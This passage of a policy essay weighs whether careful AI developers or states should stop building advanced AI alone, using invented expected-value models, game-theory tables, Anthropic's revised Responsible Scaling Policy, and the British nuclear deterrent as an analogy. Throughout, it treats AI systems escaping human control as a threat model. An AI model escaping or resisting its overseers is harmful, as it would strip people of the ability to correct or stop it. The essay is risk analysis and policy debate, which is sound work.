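An example with invented figures shows why the distinction matters. Suppose one country's AI project has a 20 per cent chance of a loss of control that ruins everyone, and a second country must decide whether to stop its own project. If it stops, the chance of ruin is 20 per cent. If it continues, and its project has an independent 10 per cent chance of failing in the same way, the chance rises to 28 per cent. If both projects would fail for the same underlying reason, the second adds less than 8 points, but it still wouldn't reduce the risk from the first. On safety grounds alone, the second country should stop even though its rival will not.

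Now suppose that whoever builds the technology first and keeps control of it will dominate the other side. If the second country stops, its rival will dominate it unless the rival's AI escapes, so the chance of domination is 80 per cent. If it continues, and has an even chance of winning when neither system escapes, that chance falls to 36 per cent. Continuing therefore adds 8 points to the chance of ruin and takes 44 points off the chance of domination. By expected value, the country should continue if ruin is less than 5.5 times as bad as domination, and stop if it is more. Under this assumption, the rival's refusal to stop is a reason to build, because AI is an instrument of power as well as a hazard.

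In this example, the rival's carelessness does not affect which choice is better, although people who want to build first often point to it. If the rival's project had a 60 per cent chance of causing ruin, continuing would add 4 percentage points to the chance of ruin and take 22 off the chance of domination, so the reduction would still be 5.5 times the increase. When the rival's AI escapes, everyone is ruined whatever the second country did, so those cases cannot favour either choice.

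A rival's carelessness does become a reason to build if the careful country's AI could prevent the rival's AI from escaping. Suppose that the careful country's AI, as long as it stays under control itself, halves the original 20 per cent danger from the rival. Continuing then brings a 19 per cent chance of ruin, slightly less than the 20 per cent from stopping. People who fear a loss of control but still want a careful developer to go first are usually counting on this kind of protection.

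### How conclusions follow the mix

Most people in the debate think AI is both a hazard and a source of power, and what they recommend depends on which they think is larger. Game theorists have described the possibilities.

| How a state sees advanced AI | Best choice if the rival stops | Best choice if the rival continues | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly an instrument of power | Build | Build | Prisoner's dilemma, if both would rather that both stopped |
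| A large hazard and a large source of power | Stop | Build | Trust dilemma |
| Mainly a shared hazard | Stop | Stop | Stopping is best in any case |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, attribute the first row to supporters of racing. They reply that racing increases the risks by making developers sacrifice caution for speed, and also makes rivals more likely to race. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, defend the second row for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. In their example, a state sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence, with human survival at stake. The state does best if both sides hold back, but if its rival races, it does better to race too. So even an argument that racing is self-defeating does not necessarily support unilateral restraint.

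Roussel and colleagues show what would move a state into the third row. In their model, winning the race safely is a gain of 1 and losing control is a loss of *C*, which can be much more than 1. They assume that a racing state runs a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Above a certain value of *C*, a state does best to pause even while its rival races. This threshold can differ between the leader and the follower, so a leader that fears catastrophe might rationally stop while a less fearful follower tries to overtake it. States that are nearly level are the most likely to race.

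The model gives no reason to think that today's governments are past the threshold, and Roussel and colleagues say that room for a moratorium currently looks limited. Their 15 per cent is also a rough figure, inferred from surveys about AI in general rather than about a race by one state. The model is more useful for showing what the parties disagree about.

President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins" belongs in the first row. Amodei belongs in the second, because he would slow down only as much as the democracies' lead allows. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe three dangers: being overtaken by a rival, setting off a war, and losing control of the AI. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races. They want the United States to work on safety both alone and with others, partly because they think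 China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are wrong about China, the first two dangers matter more and their advice is harder to follow.

The same dependence appears among Anthropic's critics. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026), an anonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, calls the company's strategy of racing ahead and then pausing deeply flawed. But CA23 allows that it might be optimal if the risk of misaligned AI (AI with aims its developers did not intend) were negligible.

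### Alexander's nuclear powers and Pace's Goodistan

In the autumn of 2026, several writers who all took loss of control seriously drew opposite lessons from nuclear weapons. The American blogger Scott Alexander started the argument on 31 October with *Against SURA* (Alexander 2026). He coined the name, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", for the view that careful companies, their employees and their countries must stop regardless of what rivals do. His own first choice was a global pause. If that failed, he wanted the careful companies to be in the lead, so that they could pause together for as long as their lead lasted and use the time to make AI safe. He opposed SURA mainly because he thought it would eliminate this fallback.

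Alexander (2026) had acknowledged the hazard in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, which cited a survey of 1,580 AI researchers. Over half of them saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. But Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected in *Contra Scott on SURA* that the fallback amounts in practice to open nationalism about AI. In both plans, people who believe they are the good side build dangerous technology as fast as they can to get it before the bad side does. Buterin was right about the racing stage, but the plans differ in what follows, because Alexander's companies are supposed to stop at the brink. The objection is strongest if they would not stop.

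Alexander replied with four analogies, which *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quoted on 3 December. He said he would like everyone to give up nuclear weapons by treaty, but did not think a country should scrap its whole arsenal alone while its enemies stayed armed. He also would not ask Ukraine to surrender, Democrats to drop out of elections, or honest people to leave Twitter to the dishonest. He admitted that none of the analogies was perfect.

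The nuclear comparison fits the danger that one country will use AI to dominate another. A state with no nuclear weapons cannot retaliate in kind against a nuclear attack, and a state with much weaker AI might be unable to protect its computer networks. But the comparison exaggerates how much a country gives up through restraint. Alexander was talking about a country that gets rid of all its weapons, whereas a country that stops training stronger models keeps its existing models and its armed forces. A closer nuclear equivalent would be declining to build the next generation of missiles.

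The nuclear comparison fits loss of control of AI badly, because a warhead in storage is almost harmless to its owner. Suppose instead that each warhead had a 1 in 10,000 chance every year of exploding in storage. A country with 5,000 of them could expect a nuclear explosion on its own territory about every two years. It might still want a few to deter its enemies, but it would have a strong reason to get rid of the rest whatever its enemies did.

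Alexander's comparison with elections has a different weakness. An election has one winner, so a party that drops out hands power to its opponent without changing the number of governments. Several companies can develop AI at once, so if one of five stops, four dangerous projects remain instead of five, though the other four may gain customers and staff.

Pace answered with stories of his own. In one, the reader governs Goodistan, which has all the nuclear weapons it could want. In this world, firing more than 100 nuclear weapons kills every crop and then everyone. Badistan is secretly building enough of them to threaten extinction and seize power. Thirdistan finds out and races to build the same weapons, planning to seize power first and then disarm Badistan. Goodistan discovers Badistan's plan and disrupts it. Pace asks whether Goodistan should now reward or punish Thirdistan, and he clearly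 expects the reader to choose punishment.

Good intentions do not make Thirdistan's weapons any less deadly, a point the story captures and Alexander's analogies leave out. But Pace made the case easier by having Goodistan stop Badistan before it has to decide about Thirdistan. Alexander was asking what to do when nobody can stop Badistan. In that case Thirdistan can make the usual argument that its weapons will deter Badistan from using its own, and Goodistan has a much harder decision. It also matters that these weapons kill only when somebody fires them. They are aimed weapons whose use would do enormous harm to everyone, much like real ones if the nuclear winter hypothesis is right.

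Goodistan is a better model of a different AI risk, that whoever wins the race will use AI to take power. Thirdistan wants to rule, so it is doing wrong even if there is no violence. Pace told a similar story about Mexico, where one militia plans to overthrow the government before the drug cartels do, and promises to restore democracy afterwards. Both stories imply that outsiders should judge a developer by what it could do with its power, however careful it is.

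Pace's shortest story is the closest match to the risk of losing control of AI. An employee works at a company that used to study AI safety but is now building a doomsday device, because a competitor is building one and the company thinks its own staff are more upright and slightly better at safety. A doomsday device endangers whoever builds it, and a second one gives no protection from the first. But calling AI a doomsday device assumes that care can't make it safe, which is the main question. Alexander believes that a careful company has a real chance of making it safe, and perhaps of using it to prevent the disaster a careless company would cause. Pace's story is the better guide if care lowers the risk only slightly. If care lowers the risk a great deal and the careful company also builds the device first, the story leaves out the best reason for staying at the company.

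### Other limits of the comparison

The comparison has other critics. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI and collected the standard objections, namely that AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect, comes largely from private developers, and poses risks that experts dispute. Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful despite these objections, because finding out that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself a useful lesson. This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but it does not justify applying conclusions about nuclear weapons directly to AI.

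In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She accepts one similarity. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that may eventually harm millions. But a launch kills people directly, whereas a released model causes harm later, when people misuse it on a large scale, for instance to develop biological weapons. Nothing in the nuclear world is comparable to selling such a capability to the public.

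Misuse of this kind falls between a weapon aimed at a rival and a hazard shared by everyone. The person who misuses the model chooses a target, but the developer does not, and the victims may live in the developer's own country. They are no safer if a second company sells an equally dangerous model. For a company deciding whether to release such a model, misuse is therefore much like a shared hazard.

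*Commercial benefits.* Lackey could count the money saved on missiles as a reason to disarm, but stopping AI development costs money and may delay new treatments for disease. Eoin McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, expected advanced AI to improve healthcare and green technology. He also noted that governments tightly guard nuclear weapons, while private firms lead the development of AI. A country that stops developing AI might still benefit from a rival's work, as Americans could not from Soviet missiles, if for example a Chinese model discovers a drug that cures American patients.

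Everyone who heard the case for unilateral disarmament in 1958 knew what one bomb had done to Hiroshima. AI has caused nothing comparable, and the Hugging Face incident is a weak substitute, so it is harder for a developer that stops to persuade others to follow. But Hiroshima did not produce disarmament either. Hatz describes research on the years from 1944 to 1951, when the shock of the bomb won a serious hearing for proposals that would normally have seemed naive. The American Baruch Plan would have had an international body take over all dangerous nuclear work, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Governments have also acted without a catastrophe. In 1995 they agreed to ban blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them in battle, though few armies badly wanted them.

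The Soviet suspicion has a modern counterpart in China, which, according to TechRadar, called the American companies' appeal for a slowdown a "Cold War tactic". A leader that proposes a mutual halt is asking its rivals to accept second place, so they may see even a sincere proposal as a bid for power. A leader that stops alone and asks for nothing in return is less open to this charge, because its rivals remain free to catch up.

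Satellites can count missile silos. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI cannot be counted like this and that tests of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments may reach different conclusions about who is ahead. This makes a mutual agreement harder to verify, and so harder to reach and to keep. Hardin objects that disarming alone ignores the better option of disarming together, but this objection is weaker for AI because the better option is less likely to be available. Waiting for a treaty may therefore take longer, though this does not show that unilateral restraint is good. Some of the proposals Hatz reviews would regulate advanced chips much as nuclear agreements regulate uranium and plutonium, which would help with the largest training runs but less with improvements in method.

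*Copying and theft.* A thief who steals a warhead has only one warhead, while a thief who copies an AI model has everything its developer spent a fortune to make, and the developer may not notice. Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project, America's wartime programme to build the bomb, despite its heavy security. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord saw in this a problem for plans to leave AI safety work until just before the most powerful systems arrive. With security no better than the Manhattan Project's, key ideas would leak and rivals would be close behind, leaving little time for the work. CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month's lead to use in any case. If these claims are right, a careful developer that races ahead is partly building for its careless rivals, which makes the case for going first much weaker.

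A state with enough missiles hidden at sea can stop building and remain safe, even if its rival builds thousands more. An AI lead is less durable, because the best model in the world may be ordinary a year later. A country that relies on its lead for protection must therefore keep training stronger models, and each of them may bring a new chance of losing control.

*Defensive uses.* Nuclear weapons can threaten an attacker but do little to stop an attack under way. AI can find software weaknesses and help repair them before anyone exploits them, which gives even people who see it as a hazard some reason to want good models in careful hands. In early December 2026, the American government and eight large technology companies urged a rapid change to new forms of encryption after advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. If a less careful developer had made those advances first, defenders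 might have learned of the weakness in existing encryption from an attack. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, wrote that some of AI's new abilities might have terrifying consequences, especially if American firms with closed models did not have a large lead.

This is the best protective argument for continuing, but it is stronger for some dangers than for others. Engineers can fix a software flaw within days, but there is no such fix for a new pathogen, and Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who fear that AI will favour attackers in biology. The argument is weakest for loss of control. A system strong enough to stop an escaped AI might itself escape, so a developer that builds one for protection has to be right about how well it can control the system.

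## The expected-value argument applied to an AI developer

AI developers who fear losing control of AI but keep building it usually defend themselves by comparing outcomes, much as Lackey compared death tolls. They say that if they stopped, someone less careful would build the same systems and the world would be in more danger. Anthropic makes this argument in its safety policy, and Alexander has explained what a careful company would gain by continuing to compete.

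### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards a model at each level would need. The company would pause training or delay release if its models were about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

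The first version of the promise had a footnote that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a clearly bad actor was advancing so recklessly that it threatened imminent global catastrophe. The second version made this exception much wider, in a clause Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because its models would then add little to the risk. In that case it would admit how large the overall risk was and press the American government to regulate.

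Few people outside the company gave the exception much attention, and some inside it talked as if it didn't exist. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy tied them to the mast, like Ulysses.

In February 2026 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the commitment. Anthropic reasoned that the level of risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund mention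 another reason for the change. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had reached a threshold, because doing so could force an expensive pause.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its existing protections against the use of its models to make chemical and biological weapons. Stronger measures, such as security good enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model, are now recommendations for the industry. Anthropic also publishes safety goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments, and a Risk Report every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead partly by arguing that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs in the report. If that argument is a major part of the justification, the company's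 board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

An appendix lists what Anthropic will do in three situations that depend on its competitors:

- *Anthropic is ahead.* It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. It will then delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
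- *Every competitor is careful.* It has strong evidence that all the developers with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument themselves. It will then match or exceed their safeguards, and delay for as long as this takes.
- *One competitor has a better safeguard.* If Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay anything.

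In the appendix, Anthropic does not promise to delay in a close race against a careless competitor, the situation that led it to rewrite the policy. Anthropic had revised the document four more times by July 2026 without changing this. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. It also sets a very high bar for a "highly capable" model. Either the company's models must be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or the pace of AI progress must have doubled, plausibly because AI is doing the research. The July revision clarified that the second test is not met if AI's help merely keeps progress steady as other sources of progress slow down.

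Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, though he prefers that it say so in advance rather than break them quietly later. Habryka called the old policy obviously unworkable but still wanted Anthropic held to account for abandoning it. Williams and Freund initially disliked the change but later changed their minds, because they preferred an honest statement to a commitment the company would not keep. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. If they were right, the old promise protected the public much less than it seemed to, and the new policy mostly made this clear.

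### Holding a lead and spending it

Alexander's "Against SURA" says what a careful company should do with its place in the race. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, explains that Alexander sorts strategies into two classes. Plan A, his first choice, is to work for a global pause, though he thinks it will probably fail. Plan C covers everything else, and Vitalik Buterin breaks it into four steps:

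1. Companies that take the risk of misaligned AI seriously race to widen their lead over the others.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves.
3. They devote themselves to making one system as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last moment before the less careful companies catch up.

Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead resembles the second and third steps, carried out by one company.

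Alexander argues that stopping alone spoils this plan. If the careful companies stop, or their most worried employees resign, the careless companies move into first place and nobody has a lead to use for safety work. He thinks Plan A will probably fail, so much of humanity's chance of surviving depends on Plan C, and it would be foolish to wreck Plan C for a slightly better chance at Plan A. He also thinks SURA would not even help Plan A. In his view, SURA makes sense only to people who hold some mix of these beliefs: that making superintelligence safe is close to hopeless, at least during a race; that racing is wrong in itself; that racing uses up valuable time; and that resignations help to raise the alarm.

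Mowshowitz agrees that Plan A may fail and that the world should prepare for that, and he calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he doubts that it settles what any particular person or company should do next. The world may need some people working on each plan, but it doesn't follow that a frightened engineer should stay at her laboratory. He also thinks the plans conflict less than Alexander supposes, because persuading companies to take misaligned AI seriously and teaching politicians about the danger help with both. Extreme forms of SURA could harm Plan C, but he tentatively expects reasonable ones to help it slightly. He puts the burden of proof on the builder, who needs a very good reason to keep making something that might kill everyone.

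Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the risks of advanced AI, has made a similar argument about countries. He believes that the American and Chinese governments could stop their own companies from building AI that might overthrow them, if they took the danger seriously. Either government would need far more conviction to hold back while the other carried on. Without a lasting agreement, an American slowdown lets China close the gap. The United States would then have less time to pause when AI reaches its most dangerous stage, which is when a pause would do the most good. Amodei had said that a country can slow down only by as much as it is ahead, and by Shulman's argument an early slowdown uses up that lead too soon.

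Suppose the United States is nine months ahead and stops for six months now. If China keeps up its pace, three months of the lead remain. If Chinese developers rely so heavily on copying American work that they move at half speed when there is nothing new to copy, they gain only three months and six remain. Shulman's critics made this point about copying and added that China smuggles chips from the leading country. They also suggested that an American pause might turn out well if China felt less need to hurry and paused too, or if it got so far ahead that it could be careful. Shulman considered both unlikely. He accepted that copying matters, but still expected the gap to close and thought most of the slowing would come early, when it is least useful.

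Like Alexander, he compared this with nuclear weapons. He supports agreements to shrink arsenals and opposes NATO destroying all its weapons at once and then facing extortion from Russia and China. But he thinks unilateral cuts that leave a deterrent can be excellent, because deterrence does not take many weapons. An AI lead has no comparable surplus, since every month of lead a country uses now is a month it will not have later.

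A government or company that saves its lead for the critical stage risks never using it. It has to recognise that stage when it comes, and then stop despite having argued all along that stopping lets someone worse go first. That argument will sound most urgent at the end, when rivals are also close to the most powerful systems.

### A threshold for stopping

Alexander and his critics disagree about several probabilities at once, and a small model shows how these fit together. It is an illustration, and the numbers in it are invented. A careful developer must choose between continuing and stopping for good. Let:

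- *q* be the chance that the careful developer is the first to build a decisively powerful system, if it continues;
- *a* be the risk of catastrophe if the careful developer gets there first;
- *b* be the risk of catastrophe if a careless developer does;
- *r* be the chance that stopping brings about a general halt, after which there is no risk.

If the developer continues, the risk of catastrophe is *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*. If it stops and no general halt follows, a careless developer gets there first, so the risk is (1 − *r*)*b*. Stopping is safer when the second figure is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

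*r* > *q*(1 − *a*/*b*)

Suppose *q* is 0.4, *a* is 10 per cent and *b* is 20 per cent. Continuing then carries a 16 per cent risk of catastrophe, compared with 20 per cent for stopping if that has no effect on anyone else. Stopping is safer only if *r*, the chance that it causes a general halt, exceeds 20 per cent. If the careful developer is much safer, with *a* at 2 per cent, *r* must exceed 36 per cent. If the developer is no safer than its rivals, any chance of a general halt makes stopping the safer choice.

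The next table gives the value that *r* must exceed in a wider range of cases.

| Careful developer's risk as a share of its rival's (*a*/*b*) | *q* = 0.1 | *q* = 0.4 | *q* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 9% | 36% | 72% |
| One half | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| Nine tenths | 1% | 4% | 8% |
| Equal | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The answer depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*, so it is the same whether the two risks are 1 and 2 per cent or 30 and 60 per cent. The survey that Alexander cites therefore cannot settle the question, because it collected AI researchers' views on how dangerous AI is in general, not on how much safer one developer is than another.

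The threshold is also never higher than *q*. A company with a 10 per cent chance of winning should stop if stopping has a more than 10 per cent chance of causing a general halt, even if its own system would be perfectly safe. A market leader has a stronger reason to continue, but governments would probably pay more attention if it stopped, so its *r* may also be higher.

There is little evidence about *r*. *A frontier AI company should shut down*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that governments would have to take notice if a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars declared its own product too dangerous to build. Williams and Freund likewise thought that a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible signal and could have prompted others to act. Both claims are plausible, but a general halt would also require, at a minimum, that the American and Chinese governments stop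 their own companies and trust each other to keep them stopped.

The formula also assumes that no halt will happen unless the developer stops. But Plan A might succeed while the developer is still in business. If the chance of that is 10 per cent, stopping is the safer choice in the first example only if it raises the chance of a halt to more than 28 per cent. If Alexander is right that stopping alone makes a global pause less likely, stopping is the more dangerous choice for any developer that really is safer than its rivals.

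Two other assumptions in the model favour continuing. The first is that once a careful developer has built a powerful system safely, careless rivals can no longer cause a catastrophe. If that is false, going first only adds to the danger, and stopping is safer even if *r* is zero. The second is that a developer who stops does so permanently. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that Alexander's conclusions do not hold for a pause that ends if nobody follows.

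### What the model leaves out

A careful developer may make its rivals less careful by staying in the race. Mowshowitz recalls that he and many others had the impression that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, but by April 2026 he thought its products clearly were the frontier. Competitors chasing a strong model have less time to test their own. Suppose this pressure raises *b* from 20 to 24 per cent whenever the careful developer continues. In the first example, *r* then needs to exceed only 8 per cent for stopping to be safer. If the pressure raises *b* to 27 per cent, stopping is safer even with no chance of a general halt.

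Anthropic, however, claims that it reduces the danger by doing safety research and setting an example, and the 11 companies with similar frameworks are some evidence for this. If its departure would raise *b* from 20 to 22 per cent, *r* would have to exceed 27 per cent. It is hard to tell whether Anthropic raises or lowers the danger overall, because nobody can observe the same race without it.

*Lost benefits.* The model leaves out the harm of a general halt, which would delay new medicines and much else. If this harm would be a twentieth as bad as the catastrophe, *r* must exceed about 27 per cent in the first example. The absolute size of the risks now matters as well. If *a* is 1 per cent and *b* is 2 per cent, the harm of a halt outweighs the danger it removes, and the developer should continue whatever the value of *r*.

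Grace's view in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) implies that this loss is very small. She thinks the harm from regulating AI too much is minuscule compared with the harm from regulating it too little. She also thinks a world that stopped developing AI would be unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time, because people don't forget about something so valuable. This is a good answer to the fear of losing the benefits forever, but a weaker one for someone who will die of a disease during the delay.

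*Domination.* Kavka objected that Lackey counted deaths and left out Soviet domination. This model also leaves out domination. A careless company or a hostile state might avoid catastrophe and use its AI to rule everyone else. If that would be a tenth as bad as the catastrophe, a rival's victory carries an expected loss equal to a 28 per cent risk of catastrophe, and the threshold that *r* must exceed rises from 20 per cent to about 26.

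But a careful developer could also dominate others. If its victory would bring the same loss of freedom as a rival's, the threshold falls to about 13 per cent, because the two outcomes differ less. Buterin sympathises with people who do not want a small group in one country to decide who gets what from the technology. A developer that counts domination by its rivals as a harm but ignores its own power raises the threshold unfairly.

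The ratio of *a* to *b* matters more than anything else the developer has to estimate about itself, and the developer has strong reasons to underestimate it. Its staff chose to work there, often because they thought it the most responsible company, and many of them own shares in it. Buterin compares this to wars in which both sides sincerely believe they are just, and suspects that most conflicts are like this. Any company can cast itself as the careful one in Plan C. If three companies each believe they are half as dangerous as either of the others, at least two are wrong. If the rivals' risk is 20 per cent, a developer that puts its own risk at 2 per cent when it is really 18 will think that *r* must exceed 36 per cent, when it only has to exceed 4.

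The developer's estimate must also allow for the chance that it never pauses. In his reply to Buterin, part of which Pace quotes, Alexander accepts that the careful companies might fail to agree on their pause. Suppose a developer's risk is 2 per cent if it pauses at the critical stage and 20 per cent if it does not, and that the two outcomes are equally likely. Its overall risk is then 11 per cent, and the threshold for *r* falls from 36 per cent to 18 per cent. The history of Anthropic's pause commitment is a reason to take this possibility seriously, and so is the wording of the new commitment, under which Anthropic itself judges whether it has a lead and when that lead has gone.

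Anthropic's policy provides some checks on its judgement. The company will hire an outside firm about once a year to review whether it followed its own procedures, and it says external reviewers of its Risk Reports must have no financial interest in the company. But it requires external review of a Risk Report only when the report covers "highly capable" models and leaves out important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review. Williams and Freund, writing about version 3.0, said that Anthropic would in effect be grading its own homework. Mowshowitz has little confidence in the Trust. Even a thorough outside review would mainly improve the estimate of *a*. To estimate *b*, the reviewers would need similar access to Anthropic's competitors.

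## Whether one small arsenal, or one AI developer, makes a difference

A developer deciding whether to stop has to estimate how much its absence would change. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic said that one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this "accomplishes much less" than a joint pause, because it would change who is in front without starting the wider deliberation that is missing. The British had argued over a similar question for decades. At its Cold War peak, Britain's arsenal held about one per cent of the world's nuclear warheads, and it was unclear whether keeping them or giving them up would make much difference.

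### The size of the British force

By the end of the 1950s Britain had roughly 300 nuclear bombs and 180 long-range bombers, according to *Second Centers of Nuclear Decisionmaking* (Hoell, 2026). The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *UK's Nuclear Inventory* (2020) estimates that the stockpile peaked at about 500 warheads between 1974 and 1981. At that time, four submarines with American-made Polaris missiles carried the main force. Britain now has about 225 warheads, about 120 of them available for use. It has four Vanguard submarines with Trident missiles and always keeps one submarine on patrol. In 2010 the government set a ceiling of 180 warheads, but NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types* reports that it raised the ceiling to as many as 260 in 2021.

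Britain's nuclear force is small only in comparison with the American one. The Ministry of Defence's *Britain's Strategic Nuclear Force* (1980) pointed out that a single Polaris submarine carried more explosive power than all the munitions of the Second World War. The dispute was about what the British force added to the protection Britain already had from the much larger American arsenal.

### Reasons to keep it

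The ministry argued mainly that Britain gave NATO a second centre of decision. It said it trusted the American promise to defend Europe, but deterrence depends on what the enemy believes. A future Soviet leadership might convince itself that no president would risk American cities for European ones. It would find it harder to believe that Britain would hold back, because Britain's own survival would be at stake. Hoell adds that an enemy able to destroy one ally's weapons in a first strike would still face the other's. NATO first used the phrase "separate centers of decisionmaking" in a summit communiqué in 2016.

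A second centre of decision matters more when the American promise to retaliate looks weak, as some invented figures show. Suppose an enemy thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that America would retaliate, and a 30 per cent chance that Britain would if America did not. The chance that at least one of them would retaliate is then 86 per cent, so Britain's submarines add 6 percentage points. If the enemy puts the American chance at only 20 per cent, the total is 44 per cent and the same submarines add 24 points, four times as much.

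The second-centre argument therefore overlaps with the argument for insurance against American abandonment. In 1957 the defence minister, Duncan Sandys, wondered whether every American government would see things the same way once the United States had intercontinental missiles. In his preface to Hoell's paper, Brad Roberts describes the situation in 2026 as a crisis of extended deterrence, a nuclear power's promise to protect its allies with its own arsenal. The Council on Geostrategy's *Rebuilding the ladder* says that fears of abandonment are exaggerated, but that there is a growing risk that Russia will test the American promise while American forces are busy elsewhere.

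Some supporters of the British force now want to enlarge it. The Adam Smith Institute's *British Grand Strategy and Hedging in Europe* argues that Russian leaders might discount British nuclear threats in any crisis short of a large attack on Britain itself. This is a reason for more weapons only if Britain needs nuclear weapons to deter those lesser threats. The government also plans to buy F-35A aircraft for NATO's nuclear mission, but they would carry American bombs that only Washington can release, so they would not strengthen Britain's role as a second centre of decision-making.

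Insurance is an imperfect comparison, because a deterrent that fails does not compensate for the loss as an insurer would. Britain also draws its missiles from a stock that the United States maintains. If the alliance ended, Britain could keep them working for a while but not indefinitely, so they insure it better against desertion in a crisis than against a permanent break. Julian Lewis (2018) argued in *Evidence submitted by Dr Julian Lewis MP* that Britain should keep the force because future threats are as unpredictable as those of the twentieth century, but this is true for every country. Beach (2013), a retired British general, made the same objection in *How would Britain fare as a non-nuclear weapon state?* to the official fear of nuclear blackmail, pointing out that nearly all other states manage without the bomb.

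The last argument was that having its own nuclear weapons gave Britain influence over the United States. Winston Churchill told Parliament that Britain could not expect much say over American policy while it depended on American protection. Hugh Gaitskell, the Labour leader, agreed in 1960 that having its own weapons would make a difference when Britain argued with Washington. The record is mixed. Britain had a nuclear bomber force in 1956, yet American financial pressure made it withdraw from Suez. Its nuclear status did help it get a place in the negotiations that produced the 1963 test ban treaty.

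Solly Zuckerman, the defence ministry's chief scientific adviser, was with the minister and the chiefs of staff when they learned that the Cuban missile crisis was over. Lord Mountbatten, the chief of the defence staff, asked what they would have done if the Russians had not pulled back, and nobody knew. A second centre of decision can unsettle an enemy even if its leaders have not decided what they would do, but the story does not suggest that Britain had much influence over the crisis.

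### Reasons to give it up

McMahan's *British Nuclear Weapons: For and Against* (1981) disputed both that Britain's independent deterrent was credible and that it influenced Washington. McMahan concluded that Britain should disarm unilaterally, build up its conventional forces, civil defence and territorial defence, and rely on the United States to deter nuclear blackmail.

The next year, reviewing Zuckerman's *Nuclear Illusion and Reality* (1982) for the London Review of Books, he argued that Zuckerman was a unilateralist without knowing it. Zuckerman wanted to keep the British force. But he also thought that NATO had far more nuclear weapons than it needed, that Britain's made sense only as part of NATO's, and that the European allies should spend what they could on conventional forces. If so, Britain could scrap its weapons and spend the money on something more useful. Zuckerman's reply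 on the letters page did not address this argument.

McMahan noted that the ministry had just ordered about a hundred new rocket motors for Polaris at a cost of several hundred million pounds. The submarines that will replace the Vanguards have a budget of £31 billion, with another £10 billion in reserve. The Federation of American Scientists' *Delays, Deferment, and Continuous at-Sea Deterrence* criticises the government for reporting nuclear spending in a way that makes it impossible to see what each programme costs to run.

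*Becoming a target.* Zuckerman thought the Soviet Union would attack Britain in a war whether or not Britain had nuclear weapons, because Britain belonged to NATO. McMahan answered that the attack would probably be smaller if there were fewer targets. This could matter a great deal to people in Glasgow, which is about 40 kilometres from the submarine base on the Clyde, though American bases elsewhere in the country would have remained targets.

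A small nuclear arsenal can add to the risk of accident and miscalculation. In February 2009 a British and a French submarine, each able to carry nuclear missiles, collided in the Atlantic, though neither leaked radiation. A second centre of nuclear decision-making can also make a crisis harder to control, because its unpredictability worries allies as well as enemies. In 1962 US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara called small independent nuclear forces "dangerous, expensive, prone to obsolescence, and lacking in credibility as a deterrent", though he later said he had not meant Britain's.

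One argument for British disarmament is that keeping nuclear weapons encourages other countries to acquire them. If Britain needs nuclear weapons even though the strongest nuclear power protects it, countries without such an ally need them more. McMahan thought the reasons for a small deterrent applied to most states, if not all. But fear of a hostile neighbour has probably influenced other countries more than the example of either Britain or the superpowers.

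### The small-difference dilemma

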